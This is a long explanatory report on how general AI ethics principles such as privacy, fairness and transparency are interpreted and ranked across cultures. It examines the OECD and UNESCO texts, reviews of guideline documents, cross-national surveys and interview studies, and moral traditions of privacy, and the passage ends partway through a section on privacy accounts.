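# How general AI ethics principles adapt to local cultures, and how collections of cases could document it

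## What are general AI ethics principles, and why does culture matter to them?

AI ethics principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as "AI should be fair" or "people should be able to learn how a system reached its decision". Governments, international organisations, companies and professional bodies have issued hundreds of documents containing such principles, most of them since 2016. Transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy appear repeatedly in these documents.

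Even when people agree on the wording of principles such as fairness and privacy, they still have to work out what those principles require of a particular lending system or phone app, and people in different places reach different answers. Researchers disagree about why. People may hold different values or interpret the same values differently. They may also live under different laws, have less money, or have less say over the technology that reaches them.

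### From a value to a practice

A value is something people hold to be good or important, such as privacy for a grandmother, two parents and a teenage daughter who all use a health chatbot on the same phone. A principle turns a value into a demand, for instance that a health chatbot must protect its users' privacy. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that principles "unpack the values underlying them more concretely" so that governments can build those values into policy.

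An interpretation is what people in a given place take a principle to mean and require. Two families may both agree that "the chatbot must protect privacy" but interpret it differently. One may think each person has their own privacy, so parents shouldn't read their daughter's questions about contraception. The other may think privacy means keeping the household's information from outsiders, so a mother who reads the grandmother's medication reminders is looking after her.

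Practice is what designers and users then do. A designer who reads privacy as personal adds a PIN for each user, sends notifications that reveal nothing private and deletes the conversation when the screen locks. A designer who reads it as belonging to the household keeps a single family record and concentrates on keeping it from insurers and advertisers. Local adaptation means changing how people interpret, rank or carry out a principle to suit a particular community or country. The ranking can change even when the interpretation doesn't. For example, a team might define privacy the same way its colleagues abroad do and still let the chatbot alert a relative in an emergency.

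The chatbot's designers could support either reading with what UNESCO asks of states on health. States should ensure that the makers of health AI consider the importance of a patient's relationships with family. States should also pay due attention to privacy and ensure that people whose data a system analyses know about it and give informed consent. UNESCO leaves it to people closer to the situation to decide whose consent counts when four people type into one phone.

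### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Two intergovernmental texts are the usual reference points. The older is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times to scope it, and the OECD's governing council adopted it that May. The council updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in 2024, partly to deal with AI that generates text and images.

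The Recommendation contains five principles. AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should be open about their systems and explain them where feasible, keep them robust and safe, and be accountable for how they work. Five further recommendations to governments cover research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment and expects the countries adhering to them to do their best.

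The first 42 countries to adopt the OECD's AI principles were its 36 members at the time and six others, five of them Latin American, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in June 2025, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported, and so endorsed a principle of respect for "democratic values". This case alone is reason to be cautious about assuming that all adherents interpret the principles the same way. The principles have no clause on culture. They leave room for local variation mostly through a recurring phrase, "appropriate to the context".

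UNESCO's Recommendation is longer and involves more states. About three hundred people representing 102 member states took part in the negotiating sessions of April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). That November, 193 member states adopted the result by acclamation, according to UNESCO, so no state had to record a vote. States apply it "on a voluntary basis". The United States has since announced that it will leave the organisation, as the Chinese news outlet 环球网 reported in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026).

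The Recommendation sets out four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies), ten principles, and eleven policy areas, from data to health. It also specifies that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to it.

Most of what UNESCO says about culture is about protecting it from AI or using AI to support it. For example, UNESCO says states should examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect endangered languages and dialects, and make sure that recommendation algorithms give local content a chance of being seen. A smaller part is about how culture bears on the ethical principles themselves. Groups may define "quality of life" for themselves, as long as the definition does not violate human rights. Fairness should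 take account of the needs of different cultural systems and language groups. States should promote research into whether particular ethical frameworks apply in particular cultures. Most directly, when states make policy on the conduct of AI developers and users, they should take full account of religion and local custom, "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

Under that last clause, custom may shape how a state carries out a principle, but human rights take priority where the two conflict. The clause does not explain how to recognise a conflict. That is the difficulty in the shared-phone household, where the parents can appeal to family life and the daughter to privacy.

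Under a further provision, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to places that may have none, while respecting the receiving country's law and practices. This protects people whose governments have written no rules, but it also means that an exported chatbot may have a built-in interpretation of privacy that nobody in the household using it helped choose.

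### Counting the documents

Three reviews have examined how far the many lists of principles agree. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, coded them by hand and found eleven recurring themes. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The table gives those five and the three rarest, with some of the terms that counted towards each.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted |
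|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, bodily or mental integrity |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
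| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Some of the convergence comes from the breadth of the headings, as the right-hand column shows. For example, a document that promises unbiased data and one that promises a right of appeal both count toward the 68 for justice and fairness, though an institution could easily provide either without the other.

Jobin and colleagues noted this and gave equal weight to the disagreement among the documents, which differed on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they cover, and how to put them into effect. Of the documents that recommended transparency, some called for disclosure of source code, others of how a system uses data, and others of its limitations. Those named as responsible included developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". Many of the documents did not define privacy.

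Much of this disagreement was between different types of organisation. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions and mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. These organisations are mostly in the same few rich countries, so when a company in one country and a ministry in another interpret a principle differently, the difference may come from the type of organisation rather than from culture.

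Fjeld and colleagues (2020) selected a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents in a range of languages and sorted 47 principles under eight themes, according to the summary in *Learning about AI ethics from cases* (Knight, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). Because the documents were chosen for their prominence, they show what the best-known drafters agreed on and are a weaker guide to everyone else's views.

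*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the three reviews, covering 200 documents. They dated from 2014 to 2022 and came from 37 countries, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Knight and colleagues count 108 that earlier reviews had not included. Corrêa and colleagues identified at least 17 recurring principles and released their data openly. Privacy, transparency and accountability were again common, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, but very few documents valued truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights, the last of which matters in the case of the family with the teenage daughter.

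More recent tallies count policies instead of lists of principles. Governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions by May 2023, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. By May 2026, the OECD's online policy navigator covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. These figures indicate how much governments are doing, but we can't use them to update the three reviews, because a policy initiative can be a research grant programme as well as a list of principles.

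### Who wrote them

Nearly two thirds of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected came from the United States (20), the European Union and its member states (19), and the United Kingdom (14), which they counted separately from the EU. Four came from Japan, and one each from India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No African or South American country had issued any of them, although some may have contributed through international bodies.

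Part of this imbalance comes from how the documents were collected. The review included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, so it would have missed any text available only in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese. Corrêa and colleagues, most of whom worked in Brazil, included Portuguese and Spanish. According to Nanowerk, they still found most of their documents in Western Europe, North America and Asia, with South America, Africa and Oceania underrepresented. The imbalance therefore seems real, though its measured size depends on which languages the researchers could search.

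Guidelines for AI in healthcare, the field of the shared phone example, also come from few places. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analyses eight guideline documents. Intergovernmental organisations published two, and the other six came from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Lists from such a narrow set of places, and then a text adopted by 193 states, may agree so well because people everywhere care about much the same things. Another possible explanation is that a fairly small circle of drafters read and borrowed from one another, in which case the 84 documents represent far fewer than 84 independent opinions.

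Some AI ethics documents certainly borrowed from earlier ones. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of AI principles that drew on the OECD text of the month before. UNESCO's preamble warns that the underrepresentation of poorer countries "raises concerns about neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism". This sentence seems to be borrowed too, since it closely resembles one that three researchers in Zurich had published two years earlier in the review of 84 documents. Guidelines also influence scholarship in other countries. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 works that referred to some guideline. Of these, 43 referred to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, 40 to the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, 37 to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and only 28 to guidelines from the Chinese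 government.

There is also evidence for shared values. In *Narratives of Digital Ethics*, Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues report on a project in which eleven national academies of science conducted more than 75 interviews around the world. They had expected regions to stress different values, but found that justice, dignity and privacy mattered everywhere. They regard the OECD and UNESCO agreements as arguably a result of that. But they interviewed experts, who may well move in the same international circles as the people who draft AI principles. Shared values and borrowed wording could also both explain the agreement, since a borrowed phrase spreads more easily among people who already half believe it. Counting documents will not show how much each contributed.

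### Culture, cases and what remains to be answered

In *Global AI Ethics*, a review of more than 800 works of social science, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) describe culture as a changing repertoire of shared understandings, bound up with history, politics and economics. People can share a culture without agreeing, as Americans do when they argue about healthcare. Culture also varies by age, class, religion and region within a country, and plenty of it crosses borders, so a grandmother and a teenager in the same country may differ more from each other than from their counterparts abroad. Hagerty and Rubinov argue against treating culture as a property of countries, as when people speak of a Japanese view of robots or a German view of privacy. The anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls this habit the "trait list approach".

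Hagerty and Rubinov also show how easily people mistake something else for culture. A doctor in California was treating a Mexican immigrant with HIV who kept missing his young son's clinic appointments. The doctor asked a medical anthropologist which beliefs about medicine were keeping the man away. The anthropologist found that he drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work. The family with one phone may likewise share it because of strong views on what relatives should know about each other, or because it cannot afford a second. A designer who assumes the family has a communal idea of privacy, and removes the PIN, could be building the product around the family's poverty while believing that this respects its culture.

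Cases can supply the detail needed to tell these situations apart, which no list of principles contains. A case is a structured account of one AI system in one setting, the ethical questions it raised and what people did about them. A case collection gathers these accounts under common rules so that others can search and compare them, usually with a case schema, the list of fields required for every entry. Knight and colleagues point out that ethical reasoning often works by analogy from one case to a similar one, and that cases reveal trade-offs that general guidelines leave out. UNESCO suggests that states consider a repository on the ethical development of AI and mechanisms for sharing experience. Such collections often aim to spread good practice, meaning a way of handling an ethical question that someone judges worth copying. The term means little unless readers know who made that judgment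 and by what standard.

Researchers must answer three questions before cases can document how AI ethics principles adapt to local cultures. One is how much values themselves vary between cultures, apart from differences in interpretation, law and income.

Another question is what counts as legitimate adaptation. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a government service in Saudi Arabia that texted male guardians about women's movements, at a time when women there needed a guardian's consent to travel abroad. The service fit local law and custom well, but women protested against it on Twitter. Fitting local practice is therefore not enough to make an adaptation legitimate, and it is hard to say what else is required without taking a position on which moral claims hold everywhere.

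The remaining problem is record-keeping. A useful entry on the shared phone would have to show what the designers understood by privacy, which household members they asked, whether the family shared the phone by choice, and what happened to the daughter.

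## Do people in different countries hold different values about AI, or read the same values differently?

When people in two countries disagree about what an AI system should do, they may hold different values, rank the same values differently, interpret them differently, or face different circumstances. Researchers have studied this with online games, choice experiments and interviews. Some of their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

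### Four kinds of difference

The household that shares one phone can illustrate all four differences. A family that saw no reason to keep anyone's messages private would hold different values from one that cared about privacy. Two families that care about both privacy and safety may rank them differently, so that one wants the chatbot to tell a relative when the grandmother stops taking her heart medicine and the other doesn't. They may interpret privacy differently, as belonging to each person or to the household. Or they may agree on all of this but behave differently because only one can afford a second phone.

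A researcher can find out whether people hold a value by asking whether they mind when somebody violates it and nobody gains. To find out how people rank values, the researcher has to make them give up some of one thing to get another, and make sure that everyone has the same definitions in mind. To find out whether people interpret a value differently, it helps to describe a single scene, such as a mother reading her daughter's messages, and ask whether it breaches anyone's privacy. To test whether circumstances explain a difference, the researcher can change them, for example by giving a family that shares a phone a second one and seeing whether they go on sharing the first.

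Ordinary survey questions don't distinguish between holding different values and reading the same values differently. Someone who rates privacy as "not very important" in a health app may not care about it, or may care more about getting free medical advice. They may be thinking of privacy from relatives when the researcher meant privacy from insurers, or live in a country where a strict law already deals with the problem. A designer would need to build something different in each case, but can't tell from the rating alone which one applies.

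### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to compare moral preferences about AI across countries began in 2016, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a game called the Moral Machine online. Players saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and some included cats and dogs.

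*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. On average, players preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The study then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their average choices. The "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" one included Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The "Southern" one combined Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than players in the other clusters.

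These differences are mostly in ranking. Players in all three clusters gave weight to the lives of both old and young, but traded them off at different rates. Some of the variation also followed countries' circumstances. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status. Someone who lives where there are few safe crossings may forgive jaywalking without respecting the law any less.

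Critics pointed out that the players were volunteers who had come across a website, and were disproportionately young, educated and male, so they didn't represent their countries. Critics also objected that the game made players choose between victims. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added an option to treat people equally, and most respondents chose it when the victims differed in personal traits such as sex or social status. The original format had therefore produced some of the apparent preference for ranking people, which makes national differences in that preference hard to interpret.

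The clusters also call for some caution, because a clustering procedure sorts countries into groups whether or not there are sharp boundaries between them, and it works on averages. It is also unclear what to do with the results. A German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that cars should not choose victims by age, sex or other personal features, and a finding that many people would do so is a weak argument against that conclusion.

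### Choosing between AI systems

In a more recent experiment, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AI ethics principles against each other. They recruited 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They turned each of the eleven principles from the review of 84 documents into a label with an icon and two or three short promises. For privacy, participants read that the system kept user data secure and that its designers had made privacy rights a core principle.

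Each participant imagined one situation, either medical treatment, a bank loan application or a course taught by AI. They then made eleven choices between two AI systems, each displaying four of the principles. This method, which economists call a discrete choice experiment, lets the researchers work out the weight of each principle from the pattern of choices, without asking participants to rate its importance.

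Privacy had the greatest weight overall (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Weights were measured relative to solidarity, which was set at zero, and sustainability (0.016) was not distinguishable from it. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other offered solidarity, the model predicts that about 56% of people would choose the one with privacy. The predicted share is about 60% in Australia and 52% in China.

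The main country differences were these:

| Country | Principles weighted differently from the overall result |
|---|---|
| China | Lower: non-maleficence (−0.157), privacy (−0.153), justice and fairness (−0.083), trust (−0.080), freedom and autonomy (−0.075), responsibility (−0.073) |
| Australia | Higher: non-maleficence (+0.196), privacy (+0.135) |
| United States | Higher: trust (+0.104) |
| Germany | None |

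Changing the application had effects of similar size. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) gained 0.150 in the medical setting, about as much as it lost in China. Fairness gained 0.114 in the loan setting and became the most valued principle. People seem to want safety most from systems that might injure them and fairness most from systems that might reject them. A company that compared Chinese users of a loan app with Australian users of a medical app would find a large difference in values, but much of it would come from the apps rather than from culture.

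The Chinese results are hard to interpret because the weights in this kind of model reflect both how much people care about a principle and how consistently they choose. If participants in China had clicked a little more randomly than the others, all their weights would have shrunk towards zero. The results come close to that pattern. Nine of the eleven principles had lower weights in China than overall, and the two exceptions, sustainability and solidarity, were near zero to begin with. Carroll and colleagues tested for this and found that the countries differed, but the test they reported doesn't show whether they differed in preferences, consistency or both. They also recruited the Chinese participants through a different online panel, and those participants were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans.

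The promise of privacy fairly clearly swayed Chinese participants less than Australian ones, but it is much less clear that Chinese participants put privacy below other principles. Privacy ranked first overall and fifth in China, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust, and more random clicking would not by itself change the order of the principles. But the five weights in China are close together. Fairness had 0.141 and privacy 0.076, each with a standard error of about 0.033, so even that gap could easily be chance.

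The principles also explained little of what people chose. On a standard measure of fit, where 0 means no better than tossing a coin and 0.2 to 0.4 is very good, the basic model scored 0.027. The score rose to 0.046 when the researchers let the weights vary by country and application.

The experiment measures only how people rank values when choosing products. The descriptions gave everyone roughly the same definition of privacy, so participants had little chance to show that they interpreted it differently. Someone who doesn't choose a system that promises solidarity may still care a great deal about workers' rights but think a loan app is an odd place to pursue them. Participants were also choosing between imaginary systems, and as Carroll and colleagues point out, people who say they value privacy often keep using services that put it at risk.

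### The same question in another language

The experiment had versions in English, German and Simplified Chinese. The researchers checked the translations by back-translation, having a second person translate each one back into English and comparing the result with the original. They repeated this where the result was poor. The headings still differ in meaning. "Non-maleficence" became *Kein Schaden*, "no harm", in German and 无恶意, "no malice", in Chinese. A system can be free of malice and still injure someone, so the Chinese heading covers less than the German one. Non-maleficence was also the principle on which the Chinese weights fell furthest below the overall result.

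The three promises under the heading were much closer in meaning, and one of them mentioned unintentional harm, so the heading may have had little effect, but nobody can tell from the choices alone. Other terms also shifted in translation. In Chinese, "beneficence" became 仁爱, a word for benevolence with Confucian associations, and "autonomy" became 自治, which usually refers to the self-government of a region or organisation rather than a person's freedom to decide. In German, "beneficence" became *Gemeinwohl*, "the common good".

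Survey researchers call the property at stake here measurement invariance. A question has it when people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple way to write the relationship is:

answer = starting point + (sensitivity × attitude) + noise

The starting point is the answer a person gives when their attitude is at a fixed level, and the sensitivity is how much the answer changes with the attitude. If the sensitivity is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age. To compare the countries' averages, they also need the starting points to match.

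Suppose people in two countries care equally about privacy, but the translated question sounds milder in one of them, so people there agree with it more readily. Their average answer might be 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 in the other country, and a newspaper could report that they value privacy more. Answering habits can have the same effect. In some places, people tend to avoid the ends of a scale or agree with whatever the interviewer says. People also judge themselves against their neighbours, so a careful person surrounded by careful people may report only average concern.

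Researchers can test for invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in each country, by asking several questions about the same attitude and checking whether the answers relate to each other in the same way everywhere. They can't do this with only one question per value. Adding countries doesn't solve the problem, so it also applies to surveys such as the one OpenAI ran in 19 countries. A choice experiment avoids differences in how people use rating scales, because participants choose between options instead of rating them, but the results still depend on the translation.

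### Differences inside countries

Now suppose the translation is perfect and the two averages, 3.4 and 3.8, reflect a real difference in attitudes. The countries are the same size, and answers in each have a standard deviation of 1, so people typically differ from their own country's average by about a point. Each country's average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3.6, so the variance between countries is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The variance within each country is 1. Differences between countries therefore account for 0.04 of the total variance of 1.04, or about 4%, and the other 96% is variation among people in the same country.

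With a thousand respondents in each country, this gap would be about nine times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to come from sampling chance. But if the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore one from the lower-scoring country only about 61% of the time, so nationality would be a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

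The difference in averages could still help predict what a parliament will do, because even a small difference can produce quite different rules in two countries whose people are mostly alike. In the same example, about 46% of people in one country and 62% in the other would score above 3.5. If only those people supported a strict privacy law, it would fail in a referendum in the first country and pass easily in the second.

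Carroll and colleagues looked for groups that cut across countries by sorting participants according to their choices alone. Four groups fitted best:

| Group, as the researchers named it | Share | What influenced their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Almost nothing; responsibility slightly |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Most principles, fairness above all |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy, far above the rest |
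| Safety conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence, far above the rest |

This raised the measure of fit from 0.046, for the model that used country and application, to 0.073. Country still affected which group people fell into. Other things equal, an estimated 64% or so of the Chinese participants and 35% of the Australians were in the disengaged group. But all four groups had members in all four countries. Age, gender, attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of it did not predict which group people were in.

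Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged group trusts institutions to oversee AI, since responsibility was the only principle that measurably affected its choices. That effect was small, however, and is weak evidence of trust. People who were bored, or who found the lists of promises hard to tell apart, would have produced much the same pattern, and the experiment did not ask anyone for reasons.

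Other work also finds variation within countries. Wendehorst and colleagues describe an earlier survey of internet users in Bangalore, Seoul, Singapore, Sydney and New York, in which nationality affected concern about online privacy, but so did age, gender, education and income. They also divide Indian opinion on AI into at least four strands. Upwardly mobile young people tend to emphasise benefits and personal autonomy, and want the government to protect their data. Some older adults worry more about technology companies disrupting their culture. The government's account focuses on the nation, while public interest groups stress equity and resistance to corporate power.

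In small samples, differences between individuals are easily mistaken for differences between countries. Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, surveyed 21 people of nine nationalities and concluded that cultural factors, "particularly language and age", affected how people adopted AI. Eight participants were German, leaving thirteen across the other eight nationalities. The study was a pilot and may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but it can't support conclusions about countries such as Belgium or Thailand.

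### Shared values and different stories

Interviews can show how people interpret values in a way that choice experiments can't, because people can explain what they mean. Eleven academies of science took this approach in AGIDE (Academies for Global Innovation and Digital Ethics), a project led by the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Its researchers interviewed 75 experts in 28 countries between October 2022 and November 2023, and held three workshops in 2023.

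Regions did not seem to differ in which values they emphasised, so Wendehorst and colleagues concluded that the important differences were in narratives. They use "narrative" to mean a story that people tell repeatedly, with a protagonist, usually an antagonist, a conflict between them and an idea of what should happen next. Two people who both value privacy may therefore want different policies. Someone who tells a story about a citizen whom the law must protect from technology companies will want a regulator, while someone who tells a story about a community whose data foreign companies are taking may want data centres in their own country.

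To compare these stories, the researchers coded the interviews and workshops along eight dimensions, each with three typical positions. The last column of the table below shows which of the four kinds of difference each dimension falls under.

| Dimension | Typical positions | Closest kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| What "good" means | Harmony or virtue; duty; good consequences | Values held |
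| What "fair" means | Fitting one's role; equal results or opportunities; equal treatment | Interpretation |
| Who the story is about | The ecosystem; the community; the individual | Interpretation |
| Their position towards technology | Beneficiary; victim; active user | Circumstances |
| Main ethical concern | Prosperity; safety; autonomy | Ranking |
| Who threatens it | Governments; the technology industry; other users | Circumstances |
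| Preferred remedy | Culture and education; law; technology and markets | Circumstances |
| What makes a remedy legitimate | Gradual evolution; decisions by those judged able; self-determination | Ranking |

The sorting is rough. For example, a preference for law may come from living under courts that work, or from a belief that rights should be enforceable. But the sorting suggests that the finding of shared values is narrower than it sounds. A person concerned mainly with prosperity and a person concerned mainly with autonomy do differ in emphasis, in the ordinary sense of the word. Wendehorst and colleagues place that difference in the narrative and reserve "core values" for terms such as justice, dignity and privacy, which are so broad that few experts are likely to oppose them.

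Five types of narrative emerged from the coding:

- In the "Coloniality" type, told by several participants speaking about the Global South, a community risks exploitation by foreign governments and companies and seeks control over its own technology. Some contributors, including some from Africa, put more hope in international law than in local industry.
- In the "Beneficiary" type, common among contributions on India, Thailand and parts of the Middle East, technology mainly brings benefits, and people have few ethical worries about it beyond prosperity.
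- The "Harmony-Opportunity" type, associated with East Asia, combines an ideal of harmony with confidence in using technology. Contributors on Japan worried mostly about malicious users, while the narrative associated with China gave the government the job of deciding in the general interest.
- In the "Silicon Valley" type, individuals pursue opportunities and trust companies and markets to provide them.
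- In the "GDPR" type, named after the EU law, individuals have rights that technology companies threaten and that legislators must defend.

Wendehorst and colleagues warn against treating these as the outlook of whole regions, and give many exceptions. In the Nordic countries they found a narrative more focused on the community, less suspicious of the technology industry and keener on education than on regulation. But Denmark had moved towards the GDPR type after several scandals, including one in which schoolchildren's personal data went to Google. In Central and Eastern Europe, where trust in government has historically been low, people worried more about state surveillance. History and recent events seem to explain much of this variation, and they can change a country's dominant narrative within a few years while its people still value privacy.

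The project's researchers acknowledge its limits. They conducted the interviews in English and found many of the experts through other experts, so they may have sampled a small international "bubble". Established experts may take unusual positions because doing so earns them a reputation, and younger people were largely missing. Interviewees chose which technologies to discuss, so one might have had care robots in mind and another facial recognition. Much of the material is second-hand because the experts also reported on dominant opinions in the regions they knew. The project conducted 75 interviews in 28 countries, an average of fewer than three per country.

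One exercise in the final workshop did hold the subject constant. Twenty-three working-group members, split into five groups, discussed six imagined futures between them, on subjects including public space, social media and climate. At least two groups discussed each future. Groups discussing the same future came up with similar values, but the values changed considerably from one future to another. The participants had worked together on the project, so their agreement is weak evidence about people in general. Still, it fits with the choice experiment, in which people's priorities differed about as much between a hospital and a bank as between countries.

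### Asking what the words mean

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with AGIDE's conclusion. The researchers interviewed 14 experts from ten countries (three from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica). They asked about five common terms (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) and found that the experts' interpretations differed from those in global frameworks. The experts saw privacy as collective and dependent on relationships, transparency as more about trust and accountability than technical disclosure, and fairness as equity in access and representation. The researchers call the difference between the intended and the local meaning a "translation gap".

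One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew it was going to rain. Nobody could explain it, and the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data. Publishing the tool's source code would not have helped them. Another expert said that companies preferred to work with communities that had smartphones, electricity and fast internet. A participant said that you can't call a system fair if people can't access it.

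But the wording of the researchers' request may have produced some of the variation. They gave participants the list of values with the instruction "Please define each value based on your cultural context." An expert who would otherwise have defined privacy much as a colleague in Paris would now has a reason to look for something distinctive, because it would seem odd to answer that cultural context makes no difference. If the researchers had first asked for a plain definition and then asked whether culture affected it, they could have seen how much the instruction added.

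The comparison is also lopsided, because Oguine and colleagues set the experts' definitions against the frameworks, and only two of the 14 participants were from the United States or France. A farmer in Iowa might also want to know how a machine predicts rain before handing over data. The frameworks are broader than the contrast implies. The review of 84 documents counted access and redress under justice and fairness, so an expert who understands fairness as access agrees with part of what the documents contain. A similar expert in a rich country might leave access out because nearly everyone there has electricity, in which case the difference lies in circumstances.

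The evidence for a collective interpretation of privacy also has a problem. In the supporting quotation, a participant contrasts the West, where "the individual is everything", with "eastern and indigenous cultures", and says that in Māori culture people talk about "us, rather than I". The paper attributes this to P9, whom it lists as an academic from Bangladesh. The two participants from New Zealand, where Māori are the Indigenous people, have different numbers. In a later quotation, also labelled P9, the speaker says that privacy laws recognise only the individual, while "from our perspective" privacy includes the collective.

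The numbering may be wrong, or the expert from Bangladesh may know Māori communities well, since the study accepted people who had become familiar with a culture through long professional work. Either way, the remark isn't evidence about Bangladesh, and until the attribution is resolved, readers can't be sure who "our" refers to. Both quotations that directly support collective privacy come from this one participant. Indigenous, Ubuntu and Confucian writing supports the idea much better than this study does.

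### How far the two findings agree

AGIDE and the study by Oguine and colleagues conflict less than their headline findings suggest. In AGIDE, Wendehorst and colleagues found that experts everywhere endorsed the same broad values. Participants in the study by Oguine and colleagues did not reject those values, but disagreed about what they required. The findings can both be true because the first is about which values people hold and the second is about how people interpret them.

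AGIDE's own interviews also support the second finding. In their chapter on the interviews, Wendehorst and colleagues report significant variation in what people meant by central terms such as freedom. Some interviewees understood it as freedom from surveillance or the freedom to choose what to share. Others pointed out that one person's data can expose their family and neighbours, so one person's free choice can limit other people's freedom. From an Indigenous point of view, freedom could mean that a community has jurisdiction over its own data. Nobody had told these interviewees to define freedom according to their culture, so their answers are better evidence of different interpretations than the later study provides. The researchers concede, however, that the answers partly repeat familiar stereotypes about the individualist West.

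*Situated ethics* (Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that people in different contexts give different meanings to supposedly universal principles such as privacy and transparency. The article draws on the AGIDE project and shares several of its authors, so it restates the evidence from those interviews rather than independently confirming it.

Both interview studies also relied on experts, which probably biases their results in two opposite directions. Experts who move in the same international circles make shared values look more widespread than they may be. Experts invited to speak about a particular culture have an incentive to emphasize what is distinctive about it, which makes differences in interpretation look larger. Neither study shows what non-experts think, such as the grandmother with the shared phone.

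AGIDE and the choice experiment conflict more sharply over ranking. AGIDE found no regional differences in emphasis, while Carroll and colleagues found that promises of privacy and safety had less influence in China and more in Australia. The different methods probably account for much of this. An expert in an interview can call privacy, safety and fairness all essential without having to give one up. With fewer than three interviews per country, AGIDE also could not have detected a difference like 52% versus 60% of people choosing the more private system. Its failure to find different rankings is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The best evidence that they do exist comes from four countries, and its translation is awkward at the point where the countries differ most.

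## How do particular moral traditions change what a principle requires?

Interviews provide only thin evidence that some people understand privacy as collective. Philosophers, jurists and religious scholars have worked out the idea in much more detail, and they often disagree with others in their own tradition. Any account of privacy has to settle who can complain about a breach, what counts as one, and whose consent would make the same act acceptable.

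### Privacy as one person's claim

Liberal accounts usually give the claim to privacy to an individual. *The quest for information privacy in Africa* (Jimoh, 2024) uses the South African jurist Johann Neethling's definition, under which a fact is private if the person concerned has decided to keep it from outsiders and has shown a wish to do so. A breach happens when an outsider learns it anyway. Since the individual decides what is private, consent must also come from the individual. If the teenage daughter locks her conversation with the health chatbot, her mother becomes an outsider to it, however close they are.

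The usual defence of privacy is that people need some unobserved space to make their own moral decisions, but not all Western writers start from a solitary individual. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), an early classic on data protection, gave groups and institutions a claim to privacy too. Boeken's *One for All in Privacy Law* argues for a relational account that draws on the ethics of care, a moral philosophy that begins with people's dependence on one another. Olinger, Britz and Olivier's *Western privacy and/or Ubuntu?* (2007) traces American privacy law to liberty and EU privacy law to dignity.

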